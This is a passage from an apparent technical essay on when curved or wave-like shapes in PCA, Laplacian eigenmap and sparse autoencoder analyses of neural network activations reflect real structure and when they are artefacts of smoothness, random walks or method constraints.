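The path gives an exact parabola because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. In the exponential case, the first coordinate peaks 93% of the way along the line and then falls slightly, which bends the arms of the arch inwards.

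Diaconis and colleagues wanted to explain a plot of the United States House of Representatives. They took 401 members and 669 votes from 2005, measured the distance between two members by how often they disagreed, and discounted large distances exponentially. The resulting three-dimensional plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party. The order along each horseshoe was informative, since it mostly agreed with ratings from a liberal advocacy group. Where the two differed, the difference could be explained by how members had voted. For example, two Republicans with the same rating, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, were far apart in the plot because each had taken the liberal side on three of the twenty rated votes, but never on the same one.

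The horseshoe bends because the analyst trusts only the short distances, so the bend itself is not informative about politics. Diaconis and colleagues point out that if members were evenly spaced on a line and every distance were accurate, the standard method would return a straight line.

For the same reason, Laplacian eigenmaps produce an arch even if the activations lie on a straight line, whereas PCA would produce the line. An arch in a Laplacian eigenmap is therefore evidence that the points have an order, while an arch in a PCA plot is evidence that they bend through the space, though they can bend for uninteresting reasons.

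### Oscillations in data that do not oscillate

Neuroscientists often apply PCA to the activity of many neurons over time and find components that oscillate. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that such components can appear when nothing in the data oscillates. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on that work, describes two causes, smoothness and shifts.

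As in the previous section, if a signal changes slowly, its values at nearby times are similar and the similarity fades as the gap between them grows, so the principal components are waves. Smoothness in space has the same effect, and researchers have long known that PCA on natural images gives wave-like components. Dyer and Kording compare PCA on smooth data to a filter that keeps only low frequencies. Many different signals look alike after such a filter, and very different data sets can likewise have nearly the same principal components.

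Shifts need a separate explanation, which an appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives in a few lines. Suppose every neuron produces the same bump of activity z(t), scaled by its own factor aᵢ. The population then moves back and forth along a single direction, and PCA finds one component. Now let neuron i respond slightly early or late, by a time τᵢ. For small shifts,

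aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

The second term adds a new direction, along which activity follows the derivative of the bump, positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls. The next term adds the second derivative. The components look like waves of increasing frequency, although there was only one bump with imprecise timing. In that paper, the shifts probably came from pooling neurons recorded in different sessions.

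*Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* simulated bumps of equal width with random delays, and the first two components formed a horseshoe. More specialised methods are also vulnerable, including jPCA, which is designed to find rotations in neural activity. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* applied jPCA to simulated neurons that each fired one millisecond after the one before. It produced noise when the sequence was identical in all 108 experimental conditions, but circles when the sequence started 150 milliseconds later in half of them.

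The shift mechanism matters for language models because SAE features often divide up a range of values, with one feature active for low numbers, the next for slightly higher ones, and so on. Their activity profiles are approximately shifted copies of one bump. An arch or a set of waves in the PCA of these features therefore adds little to the observation that they divide up the range.

### The principal components of a random walk

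Smooth data can also come from pure noise. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step, so nearby positions are similar only because few steps separate them. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that if the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the principal components are cosine waves, and component k has a fixed share of the variance:

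share of component k = 6/(π²k²)

The first component explains 61% of the variance and the second explains 15%. The first twelve together explain 95%, however many thousands of dimensions the walk has.

They derived this by approximating the walk's matrices for a large number of steps. The path graph from the weekday example gives a shorter route:

1. In a space of very high dimension, independent random steps are almost at right angles to one another. Assume that they are exactly so, and that each has length 1.
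2. Put the n positions in the rows of a matrix X, and let B be the matrix that subtracts each position from the next. BX then contains the steps, and BᵀB is the Laplacian L of a path with n vertices.
3. Centring X removes only the average position, which B ignores. The centred positions are therefore B⁺ times the steps, where B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of B. Their table of inner products is B⁺(B⁺)ᵀ, which is the pseudo-inverse of L.
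4. PCA on the walk therefore has the same eigenvectors as the path graph, and its eigenvalues are 1/(2 − 2cos(πk/n)). For long walks these are close to n²/(π²k²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, dividing by the total gives the formula above.

Given step 1, the derivation is also exact for short walks. A walk with seven positions has 63% of its variance in the first component and 17% in the second. Plotting these components gives the same parabola, up to the scale of the axes, as the weekdays did when Sunday had no edge to Monday. So noise with memory is enough to produce a neat arch with 80% of the variance of seven ordered points in two components.

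The arch is a true projection of the walk. Each step is at right angles to all the others, so the distance between two positions grows only as the square root of the number of steps between them. A path with that property can't be straight. But an open walk doesn't produce a full circle, which requires the last points to be similar to the first. For an ordered set such as the months, a circle is therefore better evidence than an arch.

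Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match to the predicted curves. The steps don't have to be Gaussian or equally large in all directions, as long as they vary in many more directions than there are steps. The waves also remain when momentum makes each step resemble the last. If the walk also drifts steadily one way, the first component follows the drift and the others behave like the components of a walk without drift.

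Plotting one wave against another gives a Lissajous curve, the figure that a point traces when it oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. Plotting the first component against the second gives a parabola, and plotting it against the third gives an S-shaped curve.

### Turning points in training runs

Researchers use the same plots to follow a network through training, with one point for the parameters or outputs at each saved checkpoint. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared their theory with two real training runs, one of a linear model learning to classify small images and one of ResNet-50, a much larger image network. In both, the distribution of variance across components resembled that of a random walk with drift. Training is not random, since the networks learn, but a plot of its top components can look much the same as a plot for a random walk.

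A LessWrong post, *the purposeful drunkard*, shows how easily this misleads people. Its author had plotted the path of a sampling algorithm and, seeing a clean curve, concluded with a colleague that the algorithm must be drifting in some hidden direction. Plots of a random walk later looked similar. In 5 dimensions the walk looked random, but with 250 points in 25 dimensions an arch began to appear, and in 500 dimensions the path across the plot seemed purposeful. The author had also seen people interpret plots of activations across layers as showing two behaviours, one growing with depth and one peaking in the middle layers. In most modern networks each layer adds an update to the previous layer's output, so these plots would show both patterns even if the updates were random.

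In a reply, one commenter agreed that published work contains this mistake, but argued against dismissing every such curve. If training proceeds in stages, they wrote, the first component tends to act as a "developmental clock", and the turning point of the second marks the midpoint of development, even when that is far from halfway through training. The commenter had seen this in several systems but had only part of a proof, and advised readers to treat the claim with caution.

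The random-walk formula puts the turning point of the second component exactly halfway through the checkpoints, so a turning point somewhere else needs another explanation. The model may have developed in stages, but larger steps early in training, as under a decaying learning rate, would also make the turning point come earlier. The plot can't distinguish between these explanations, so the analyst needs a separate measurement. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), for example, applies PCA to the outputs of small transformers over training. It warns that turning points may be Lissajous effects, and treats its trend as meaningful only because it matches changes in the loss on unfamiliar inputs.

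### Harmonics that hide a second dimension

Waves can also conceal structure. Consider a flat strip, evenly sampled, with length a and width b. Its smoothest functions are products of a wave along the length with j half-cycles and a wave across the width with k half-cycles, and the energy of such a function is proportional to

j²/a² + k²/b²

The first coordinate is half a wave along the strip's length, a. When the strip is more than twice as long as it is wide, a full wave along the length has lower energy (4/a²) than half a wave across the width, b (1/b²). The second coordinate is then a harmonic of the first and doesn't describe the width, and plotting the two against each other gives a parabola.

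On a strip six times as long as it is wide, the waves along the length have energies of 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36, in units of the lowest energy. The first function that varies across the width also has an energy of 36, so the first five coordinates repeat information about the length before any describes the width. An analyst who plots only the first two or three coordinates would conclude that the data form a one-dimensional curve.

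Goldberg, Zakai and colleagues (2008), in *Manifold Learning*, traced the problem to a constraint that Laplacian eigenmaps share with several related methods, including diffusion maps, which is that each coordinate must have the same variance. Stretching the narrow width to match the length takes more energy than using the length for both coordinates. They argue that Laplacian eigenmaps cannot recover a rectangular grid with an aspect ratio above 2, and show that the failure persists as the number of points grows.

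Some related methods recover a strip from noise-free data, but a little noise can make them fail. Goldberg and colleagues sampled a 1-by-6 strip and applied local tangent space alignment, which fits a flat patch around each point and joins the patches. The output was roughly a square, which is the right shape apart from stretching. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, a hundredth of the strip's width, the output became approximately a curve. All the other methods they studied gave essentially the same result.

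PCA does better on a flat strip, where its first component is the length and its second is the width, which has about 3% of the variance. It loses this advantage when the strip bends, because the bend also takes up components. For activations, this matters whenever a concept has one dominant variable and one minor one, such as a colour's hue and its saturation, or a year and the tone of a text about it. A parabola in the first two coordinates doesn't show that the data lack the minor variable. The analyst can check whether each new coordinate is a function of the earlier ones, and skip it if so. For example, on an evenly sampled strip the second coordinate is, up to scale, 2x² − 1, where x is the first.

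### Waves that come from language

Waves in language model activations may have a cause outside both the method and the model. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace them to the text on which models train. Their theory starts with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn only from how often words appear near each other. Earlier work by the same group had shown that these embeddings amount to the top eigenvectors of a matrix M, in which the entry for words i and j is approximately

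log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the two words occur together, and PᵢPⱼ is what it would be by chance.

Karkada and colleagues found that for months this entry depends mostly on the time between the two months and hardly on which months they are. They call this translation symmetry. It puts the months in the situation of the points on a circle, so the embeddings have to be pairs of sine and cosine waves. Years have the same symmetry but do not wrap around, so the theory predicts waves on a line with two ends. In both cases the entries fade roughly exponentially with separation, which also determines the size of each wave. For the months, if the circle has length 2 and σ is the distance over which similarity falls by a factor of e, the variance of the nth pair is proportional to

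σ / (1 + π²n²σ²)

With slow fading, the second pair has about a quarter of the variance of the first, so the first pair traces a dominant circle and the faster waves add ripples to it.

The predicted curves closely match both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model. The theory also explains why linear probes can predict a year from a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and adding faster waves improves the resolution.

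To test whether the circle comes from lists and date ranges, where months appear side by side, Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentions two months. The circle survived in embeddings of moderate dimension. They attribute this to the time of year's effect on many other words. If "snow" and "harvest" each appear more often with some months than with others, they carry information about the order of the months even when no two months appear together. Because many words share this pattern, it produces large eigenvalues, which barely change when a few entries of M are altered. The dimension matters because a large enough embedding would reproduce every entry of M, including the altered ones, while a smaller one keeps only the patterns that many words share.

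This is strong evidence that the circle of months reflects something in the language. In the weekday graph, the analyst had to decide which days to connect with an edge, but here December is close to January because writers use the two in similar contexts. The evidence is less direct for large language models, because they learn from much more than pairs of words. A close match with the theory shows that pair statistics are enough to produce the shape, but not that they are the only cause.

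The exponential rule also conflicts with one of the hypotheses of Modell and colleagues, that similarity is a smooth function of squared distance. When similarity fades exponentially, the squared length of a short step is proportional to the number of years it spans, so adding a point halfway between two neighbours makes the path between them about 1.4 times as long. Path lengths still put the years in the right order, but their size depends on how finely the analyst samples the curve.

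### Artefact or unsurprising consequence

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied a random walk that is pulled towards a centre with a force proportional to its distance from that centre. Once the walk has settled, the similarity between two positions fades exponentially with the number of steps between them. Karkada and colleagues found the same rule for calendar years. The two theories therefore predict the same waves with the same variances, so a PCA plot of a hundred years would be indistinguishable from one of a hundred steps of this walk.

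Both plots correctly show that neighbours are similar. In the plot of years, this is a finding about the model, because a network could have given 1950 and 1951 unrelated vectors. The waves are a real consequence of this similarity, but anyone who knew how it fades as years get further apart could have drawn them in advance. They become an artefact when the analyst treats them as further evidence, for example that the model tracks a quantity that rises and falls over the century, or that the second component is a separate factor with a turning point in 1950. Noise with the same smoothness would support those conclusions equally well.

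Smoothness does not explain every pattern. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) examined a network trained on nuclear physics data and plotted the first two principal components of its vectors for the number of protons in a nucleus. The paper compares the plot with phantom oscillations, in which each component usually has its own frequency and slower waves explain more variance. The plot instead showed a split between even and odd numbers and a periodic pattern.

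The split between even and odd proton numbers is convincing because smoothness alone would rank it last. Alternating between even and odd is the fastest wave possible on whole numbers, and in a random walk over 100 proton numbers it would account for about 0.015% of the variance, far too little to appear in the top two components. The split also has a physical basis, since nuclei with an even number of protons tend to be more tightly bound. The periodic pattern is weaker evidence by itself, because smooth data produce slow periodic components anyway.

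### How a model counts characters with a rippled curve

A model may use a shape even when smoothness fully explains it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how long earlier lines were, and whether the next word fits. In one example, the line already has 42 characters and the limit is about 50, so "tin" fits but "aluminum" does not.

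They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's second-layer activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance of these averages, and the 150 points formed a twisting, rippled curve. A random walk with 150 positions would have 91% of its variance in six components. Neither the 95% figure nor the ripples would therefore be good evidence of anything beyond smoothness, and the case for the curve depends on experiments.

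When Gurnee and colleagues removed the top components from the activations at one early layer, the model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. They compared this with removing a random subspace of the same size. Then, in the prompt with 42 characters, they replaced the average activation for that count with the average for another count. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

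They also worked out how the model compares the count with the line width, which lies on a similar curve. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a fixed offset. Waves make this easy, because shifting a wave is a rotation of its sine and cosine:

cos k(c + δ) = cos kδ · cos kc − sin kδ · sin kc

A single matrix can therefore shift every count c by the same amount δ. The inner product of the shifted count with the line width w is a sum of terms cos k(c + δ − w), which is largest when δ characters remain (w − c = δ). Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the number of characters remaining. The model represents this number and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it does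 not.

The same formula suggests that the ripples help distinguish nearby counts. With only the slowest wave, the sum would have a broad peak, and 8 characters remaining would look much like 12. Adding faster waves narrows the peak. Gurnee and colleagues describe the rippled curve as an optimal compromise between a straight line, which would not separate the counts well enough, and a separate dimension for each of 150 counts, which would be wasteful. A few waves can't cancel perfectly away from the peak, so counts a certain distance apart still look falsely similar to some degree. This similarity appeared as faint bands when Gurnee and colleagues trained a classifier for each count and plotted its responses to all the others.

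The curve also departs from translation symmetry. Ten features from a relative of the SAE divide the range of counts, and each responds to a wider range than the one before, so the model distinguishes short lines more finely than long ones. Exact symmetry would give all ten the same width. Biological perception of numbers is uneven in the same way. An analyst who assumed that similarity depends only on separation would have averaged out this unevenness.

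## Checking against experiments where the true graph is known

Nobody knows in advance what shape weekdays or years take in a model's activations, so there is no correct answer to check a plot against. In other experiments, the analyst chooses a graph, builds it into the model's input, and looks for it in the activations. The analyst can then compare the result with the known graph, but a match may reflect the input more than anything the model computed.

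### Words on a grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, tested whether a language model picks up a graph from its prompt. (This is Core Francisco Park, not the Kiho Park who proposed the causal inner product.) The procedure, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B, goes as follows:

1. Place 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid, and join horizontal and vertical neighbours.
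2. Walk at random from neighbour to neighbour, writing down each word. The resulting list is the prompt.
3. At a given prompt length, take the last 50 words and average the activations for each of the 16 words at one layer.
4. Plot the 16 averages on their first two principal components.
5. Compute the Dirichlet energy of the averages on the true grid.
6. Measure accuracy as the total probability the model gives to the current word's neighbours.

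With a long enough prompt, the plot shows a recognisable grid. Steps 3 and 4 do not use the true edges, so the analyst did not impose the grid. Rings and hexagonal lattices gave similar results, as did other Llama models and Gemma. On the ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but almost opposite each other by layer 26, matching their positions in the graph. The energy fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb. Park and colleagues suggested that the model implicitly minimises the energy to find the graph's structure.

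They also put the days of the week on a ring in shuffled order. The first two components still showed the days in a ring in calendar order, and the shuffled ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions came to follow the shuffled order, so an analyst who plotted only the first two components would have missed the structure relevant to the task.

These results are strong evidence that the activations reflect the prompt's graph, but weaker evidence that the model infers a grid, because every pair of consecutive words in the prompt is an edge.

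### Why low energy proves little

If all 16 averages were identical, the energy would be zero even though the activations would contain no graph. The energy also falls if the averages merely move closer together. Park and colleagues point out that identical averages would not give distinct points in the plot or accurate predictions. They also recomputed the energy after standardising the activations, which rules out identical averages, and found similar but noisier curves.

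A normalised energy still has to be compared with reference values. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a ring of 16 words and divided the energy by the degree-weighted variance of the averages. The first and last rows of the table follow from their formula.

| Activations on a 16-word ring | Normalised energy |
|---|---|
| Unrelated vectors of equal length | 1.07 |
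| Llama-3.1-8B, short prompt | 0.785 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1,400 tokens | 0.828 |
| Perfect circle | 0.076 |

The energy rose slightly as the ring in the plot became clearer, although the rise is within the reported uncertainty. Both measured values are much closer to the value for unrelated vectors than to the value for a circle. The plot shows only the two directions of largest variance, while the energy is calculated from all 4,096 directions, so a ring can look clean even if it accounts for only a small part of how the words differ.

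Park and colleagues proved a theorem connecting the energy to the plot. They write the activations as a sum of independent components with sizes σₖ and patterns uₖ across the words, so the energy is Σ σₖ² E(uₖ), where E(uₖ) is the energy of one pattern. If each size has a fixed minimum, and these minimums are all different, the energy is lowest when the largest components have the smoothest patterns. The smoothest pattern is the constant, which PCA removes by centring, so the first two principal components are the next two eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian.

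The measured components resembled these eigenvectors, with cosines of about 0.95 on the grid, 0.94 on the ring and 0.75 on the hexagonal lattice. Under the theorem, activations that minimise the energy must give this plot, but activations far from the minimum may give it too.

### The low-frequency theorem

*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) instead proposed a mechanism that relies on attention, which replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of that vector and those at earlier positions.

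1. They take the attention weights as given. In each layer, a word attends to some mixture of its own occurrences, its neighbours on the graph, all words, and the first token of the prompt. These four patterns cover over 70% of the attention they measured in real models.
2. As the prompt grows, all occurrences of a word within a layer converge to the same vector. Each layer then acts on just 16 vectors.
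3. Let πₓ be how often the walk visits word x. Let W have the entry πₓπᵧ for neighbours x and y and zero for other pairs, and let D hold its row sums. Leaving aside the layer's non-linear steps, attention multiplies a pattern across the words by a + bλ, where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue for D^(−1/2)WD^(−1/2), and a and b are the weights on a word's own occurrences and on its neighbours.
4. Patterns with large λ shrink least, so they dominate after many layers.

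As the prompt length and then the number of layers go to infinity, the part of the representations outside the top eigenspace of D^(−1/2)WD^(−1/2) becomes negligible compared with the part inside it. This comparison leaves out the constant pattern, which PCA removes. The theorem holds only if the non-linear steps do not amplify the patterns outside the eigenspace faster than attention shrinks them. Since D^(−1/2)WD^(−1/2) equals I − L_sym, its top eigenvectors are the lowest eigenvectors of the symmetric Laplacian L_sym, and the grid appears in the plot.

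For example, on a ring of 16 words with a = b = ½, each layer multiplies the slowest wave by 0.96 and the next slowest by 0.85. After ten layers, 0.68 of the slowest wave remains and 0.21 of the next slowest.

The weight a matters on a grid. If the words are coloured like a chessboard, neighbours always have opposite colours, so the pattern of +1 on white and −1 on black has λ = −1. Averaging over neighbours alone would flip the pattern's sign in every layer without shrinking it. If a word's own occurrences get as much weight as all its neighbours combined, the pattern disappears in a single layer.

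The theory also explains why the plotted grid is squeezed at its border. Park and colleagues attributed this to the walk visiting the border less often. In Yang and colleagues' account, visit frequencies matter because they set the weights in W, where an edge between two inner words has about 2.7 times the weight of an edge at a corner.

As another test, they replaced 1% of the steps in the walk with jumps to random words. Once the prompt was long enough, the model's predictions no longer included such jumps. The theory predicts this result, but a model that just copied each word's most frequent successors would also produce it.

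The theorem assumes that attention already follows the edges of the graph. Under that assumption, it predicts the same kind of plot for any connected graph, so the eigenvectors are properties of the supplied graph. How much we can learn about the model from the theorem depends on how well the four attention patterns describe the model.

### One round of averaging is enough

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit is a known mechanism for copying word pairs. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding token to each position, and induction heads use it to find what followed the current word earlier. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. On a random walk, the predicted word is always a neighbour of the current one.

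The grid in the plot would then be a by-product. Previous-token heads mix each word with its predecessor, which is always one of its neighbours, so a word's average representation becomes roughly the word itself plus the average of its neighbours. To test this, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector and added the average of its neighbours' vectors once. PCA on the resulting vectors showed a clear grid.

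The calculation is simple on a ring of n words. If the original vectors are at right angles and of equal length, similarity after mixing depends only on separation, so the eigenvectors are again waves. A wave with k cycles has an eigenvalue proportional to

(1 + cos(2πk/n))²

This is largest for k = 0, the constant, which PCA removes. The two waves with k = 1 come next and trace a circle. With 16 words, one round of mixing lowers the normalised energy from 1.07 to 0.40. Adding only about a quarter of the neighbours' average gives 0.83, close to what Kowalyshyn and colleagues measured with the long prompt. The ring still comes first, so weak mixing can produce a clear ring while the energy stays high.

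Arditi also disabled attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Guessing at random would give an accuracy of about 0.19.

| Heads disabled | Accuracy, approximately |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Removing the top 32 induction heads more than halved accuracy but left the grid in place, so the grid alone does not produce good predictions. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads broke up the grid as well. Individual activations also showed signs of mixing. For instance, when "math" followed "plane", its activation tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

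Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after many words, a problem Arditi acknowledges. The averages cover a fixed number of recent words, so a longer prompt doesn't make them less noisy. Repeated averaging across layers, as in Yang and colleagues' theory, might explain the delay. But their model of attention to neighbours is based on induction heads, and the grid remained without the strongest of those heads.

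### Whether the model uses the grid to predict

Park and colleagues had tested this in a small experiment. They changed the first two principal components of the last word's activation to match those of another word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Changing three components raised the rate to 68%.

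*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Jack Ransome, 2026) removes the directions instead. Deleting a three-dimensional subspace that contained the plotted grid reduced accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting a random one made no difference. With the top 32 previous-token heads disabled, accuracy was 28%, and also deleting the subspace reduced it further, to 20%. Ransome concludes that the geometry is part of how these heads contribute to the task.

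Both experiments show that the directions carry information the model needs, but not that the model uses the arrangement of the words. If neighbour mixing created the grid, the same directions also carry part of each word's identity, which a copying circuit needs. A random subspace is a weak control because three random directions out of 4,096 contain almost none of the differences between the words. A better control would delete three other directions along which the words differ just as much. Ransome also found that placing the same words differently on the grid moved the geometry to a barely related subspace, as expected from neighbour mixing.

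Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed walks on a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words. Both shapes appeared, in perpendicular subspaces, and the researchers argue that local copying would have produced a single blend. But principal component analysis can separate the shapes in a blend. For example, we can start with seven unrelated vectors for the days of the week and add to each the average of its four neighbours, two on the calendar ring and two on a ring that joins every second day. The first two principal components then trace the calendar ring, with 61% of the variance, and the next two trace the other ring, with 31%.

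A second experiment replaced the activation at the last word of a ring prompt with one from a grid prompt ending in the same word. By layer 30 of 32, this moved the model's preference 99% of the way from ring neighbours to grid neighbours. That late in the network, the activation may simply contain the finished prediction. The effect extended to grid edges that the ring prompt had never shown, but the grid prompt probably had shown them.

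Kowalyshyn and colleagues' steering result is more persuasive. They computed the average difference between grid and ring on other prompts, and adding that single direction moved the preference 45% of the way. A direction computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. Predictions for unseen edges remained hard to shift, and they conclude that copying and some representation of the whole graph operate in parallel.

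Hiding the graph makes copying harder. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), the walk takes place on 16 hidden positions, each emitting one of its own four words at random. After 2,048 tokens, the model clearly favoured words from neighbouring positions. Copying could still explain much of this preference, because the 64 words allow 768 ordered pairs, and each occurs about 2.7 times in a walk of that length. The preference also held zero-shot, when the context contained no example of the pair to copy, which is better evidence that the model does more than copy pairs.

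### Geometry that models struggle to use elsewhere

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, asked whether models can use the recovered graph for anything besides continuing the walk. They studied three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B on square grids and lines of words. They confirmed that the activations came to reflect the layout, using a normalised energy and the correlation between distances in the activations and distances on the graph.

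In the first test, the model had to name a valid next word. It was reliable when the walk was at the start of its own reply, but unreliable when the walk was in the user's message, separated from the reply by a few formatting tokens. The geometry was about equally good in both cases, if anything slightly better in the second.

In the second test, examples after the walk mapped each word to the one a fixed number of steps away, such as two rows down, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy on the 4-by-4 grid was about 40% for both one-step and two-step rules. Even this may overstate how much the models used the grid:

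- For the one-step rule, picking any word seen next to the given one scores 33%.
- For the two-step rule, the six examples use up 12 of the 16 words. The new word is a thirteenth, so picking any of the three remaining words also scores 33%.

When the prompt stated the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The geometry also weakened when the words reappeared in the examples. Longer prompts did not help.

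Frontier reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models tested were near-perfect when told the layout. *Context Is King* (2026) likewise finds that models easily form a structure from context, but how cleanly they use it depends on their scale.

This design can show whether a model is able to use a geometry it has, which neither a plot nor an energy curve can show. It does not show whether the geometry helps with the original walk. *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (2026), which studies transformers trained on known graphs, adds that the presence or absence of geometric structure is not enough to tell how a model encodes relations. For example, a star graph, where every word connects to one hub, makes the geometry unavoidable.

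### Objects in a room

Wang and Gao built their graph from the true 3D positions of objects. This is a harder test than the word grid because the model has to work out the layout from video frames rather than from a list of edges.

Colour and shape dominated the activations, so Wang and Gao first captured what each kind of object, such as a red cube, looks like by averaging its activations over many scenes with random positions. They removed the directions along which these averages vary, then divided the energy of what remained by its average over 1,000 random reassignments of activations to objects in the scene. Shrinking all the activations lowers the raw energy but doesn't change this ratio. The ratio was lowest in the middle layers, meaning that objects close together in the room had unusually similar activations there. Some of this similarity may reflect closeness in the image, since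 objects near each other in a room often appear close together on screen.

The comparison with Laplacian eigenvectors is less direct. Wang and Gao prove essentially the same theorem as Park and colleagues, that activations with minimal energy have the graph's eigenvectors as their principal components. They also show that for many objects spread evenly through a cube, these eigenvectors approach cosine functions of the three spatial coordinates. But the scenes have only 6 to 12 objects, and the theorem describes an ideal minimiser, not the activations of an existing model.

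One test of whether the spatial directions matter shifted an object's activation along one of them, and the estimate from a probe trained to read 3D coordinates moved accordingly. This shows that the direction carries position in a form the probe can read, but not that the model uses it. The model's answers suggest limited use, since swapping the objects' colours changed 41.0% of its answers about the order of distances, nearly as many as scrambling their positions did (48.6%).

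The training experiment does measure the model's answers. The table gives accuracy on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from real video, for different weights on the Dirichlet penalty.

| Penalty weight | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.3% | 29.5% | 32.3% | 35.6% | 28.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 36.7% | 39.1% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 35.8% |

A moderate penalty helps both models, though the best weight differs between them, and a large penalty makes both worse than no penalty. Wang and Gao report the best setting for each model, so the headline gains are somewhat optimistic. A competing method based on distances in the image gave no improvement, which suggests that the gains depend on the 3D graph and would not come from just any smoothing. Training with the same penalty on shuffled positions would test this more directly. Even then, the gain would show that teaching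 a model the supplied graph is useful, but not whether the model had already learned it.

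## Building the assumption into a sparse autoencoder

Most analysts who train an SAE don't supply a graph or choose a distance, but the SAE's encoder, which turns an activation into an amount of each feature, still limits what the features can pick out. This limit also affects any later grouping of the features. Some newer designs make the assumption explicit, for example by adding a smoothness penalty to the training objective.

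### Encoders as projections

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe an encoder as two steps. It multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one value per feature. It then moves this list of values to the closest point in a constraint set, which differs between types of SAE:

- ReLU, the standard type, allows any list without negative entries, so (3, 1, −2, 0.5) becomes (3, 1, 0, 0.5).
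- TopK also limits the list to k non-zero entries. With k = 1, the same list becomes (3, 0, 0, 0).
- JumpReLU combines ReLU with a projection onto lists of zeros and ones, so values below a learned threshold become zero. With a threshold of 0.8, the list becomes (3, 1, 0, 0).

The constraint set determines where in activation space a feature can be active. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active when one weighted sum of the activation's coordinates is large enough, so its region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK feature is active when its value is among the k largest feature values. If we ignore the bias, doubling an activation doubles all these values and keeps their order, so the region consists of pyramids that widen outwards from the origin.

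For a feature to match one concept exactly, its region has to contain that concept and nothing else. Each type of SAE therefore suits a different arrangement of concepts:

| Encoder | Region where a feature is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | Half-space | Those that a flat boundary separates from everything else |
| TopK | Union of pyramids | Those that differ in angle and all have the same dimension |

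A TopK sparse autoencoder needs all concepts to have the same number of dimensions, because it uses the same number of features for every input, whether the concept varies in two ways or in fifty.

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, a flat boundary can separate any one of them from the rest, so a ReLU SAE can have a separate feature for each day. Finding seven such features is therefore not evidence that the model stores the days separately. But if the model also represented a general "some weekday" concept at the centre of the circle, any half-plane containing it would also contain at least three of the days.

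### What each encoder missed

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on four data sets. The first had clusters of points in a plane. A straight line could easily separate the clusters far from the origin, but no straight line could separate those closer in. They scored features by F1, which is 1 if a feature is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a separable cluster but never above 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK did fairly poorly on both, although its best single feature captured the separable cluster well.

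The second data set had five clusters in 128 dimensions, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, so a small k missed most of the high-dimensional clusters. ReLU and JumpReLU used more features for the larger clusters and explained more than 80% of the variance in nearly all of them.

The other two data sets came from trained networks. In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, the parts of speech had different dimensions, and TopK needed a different k for each. ReLU and JumpReLU had lower F1 scores, which peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech. In DINOv2, a vision model, their scores varied widely across ten image classes.

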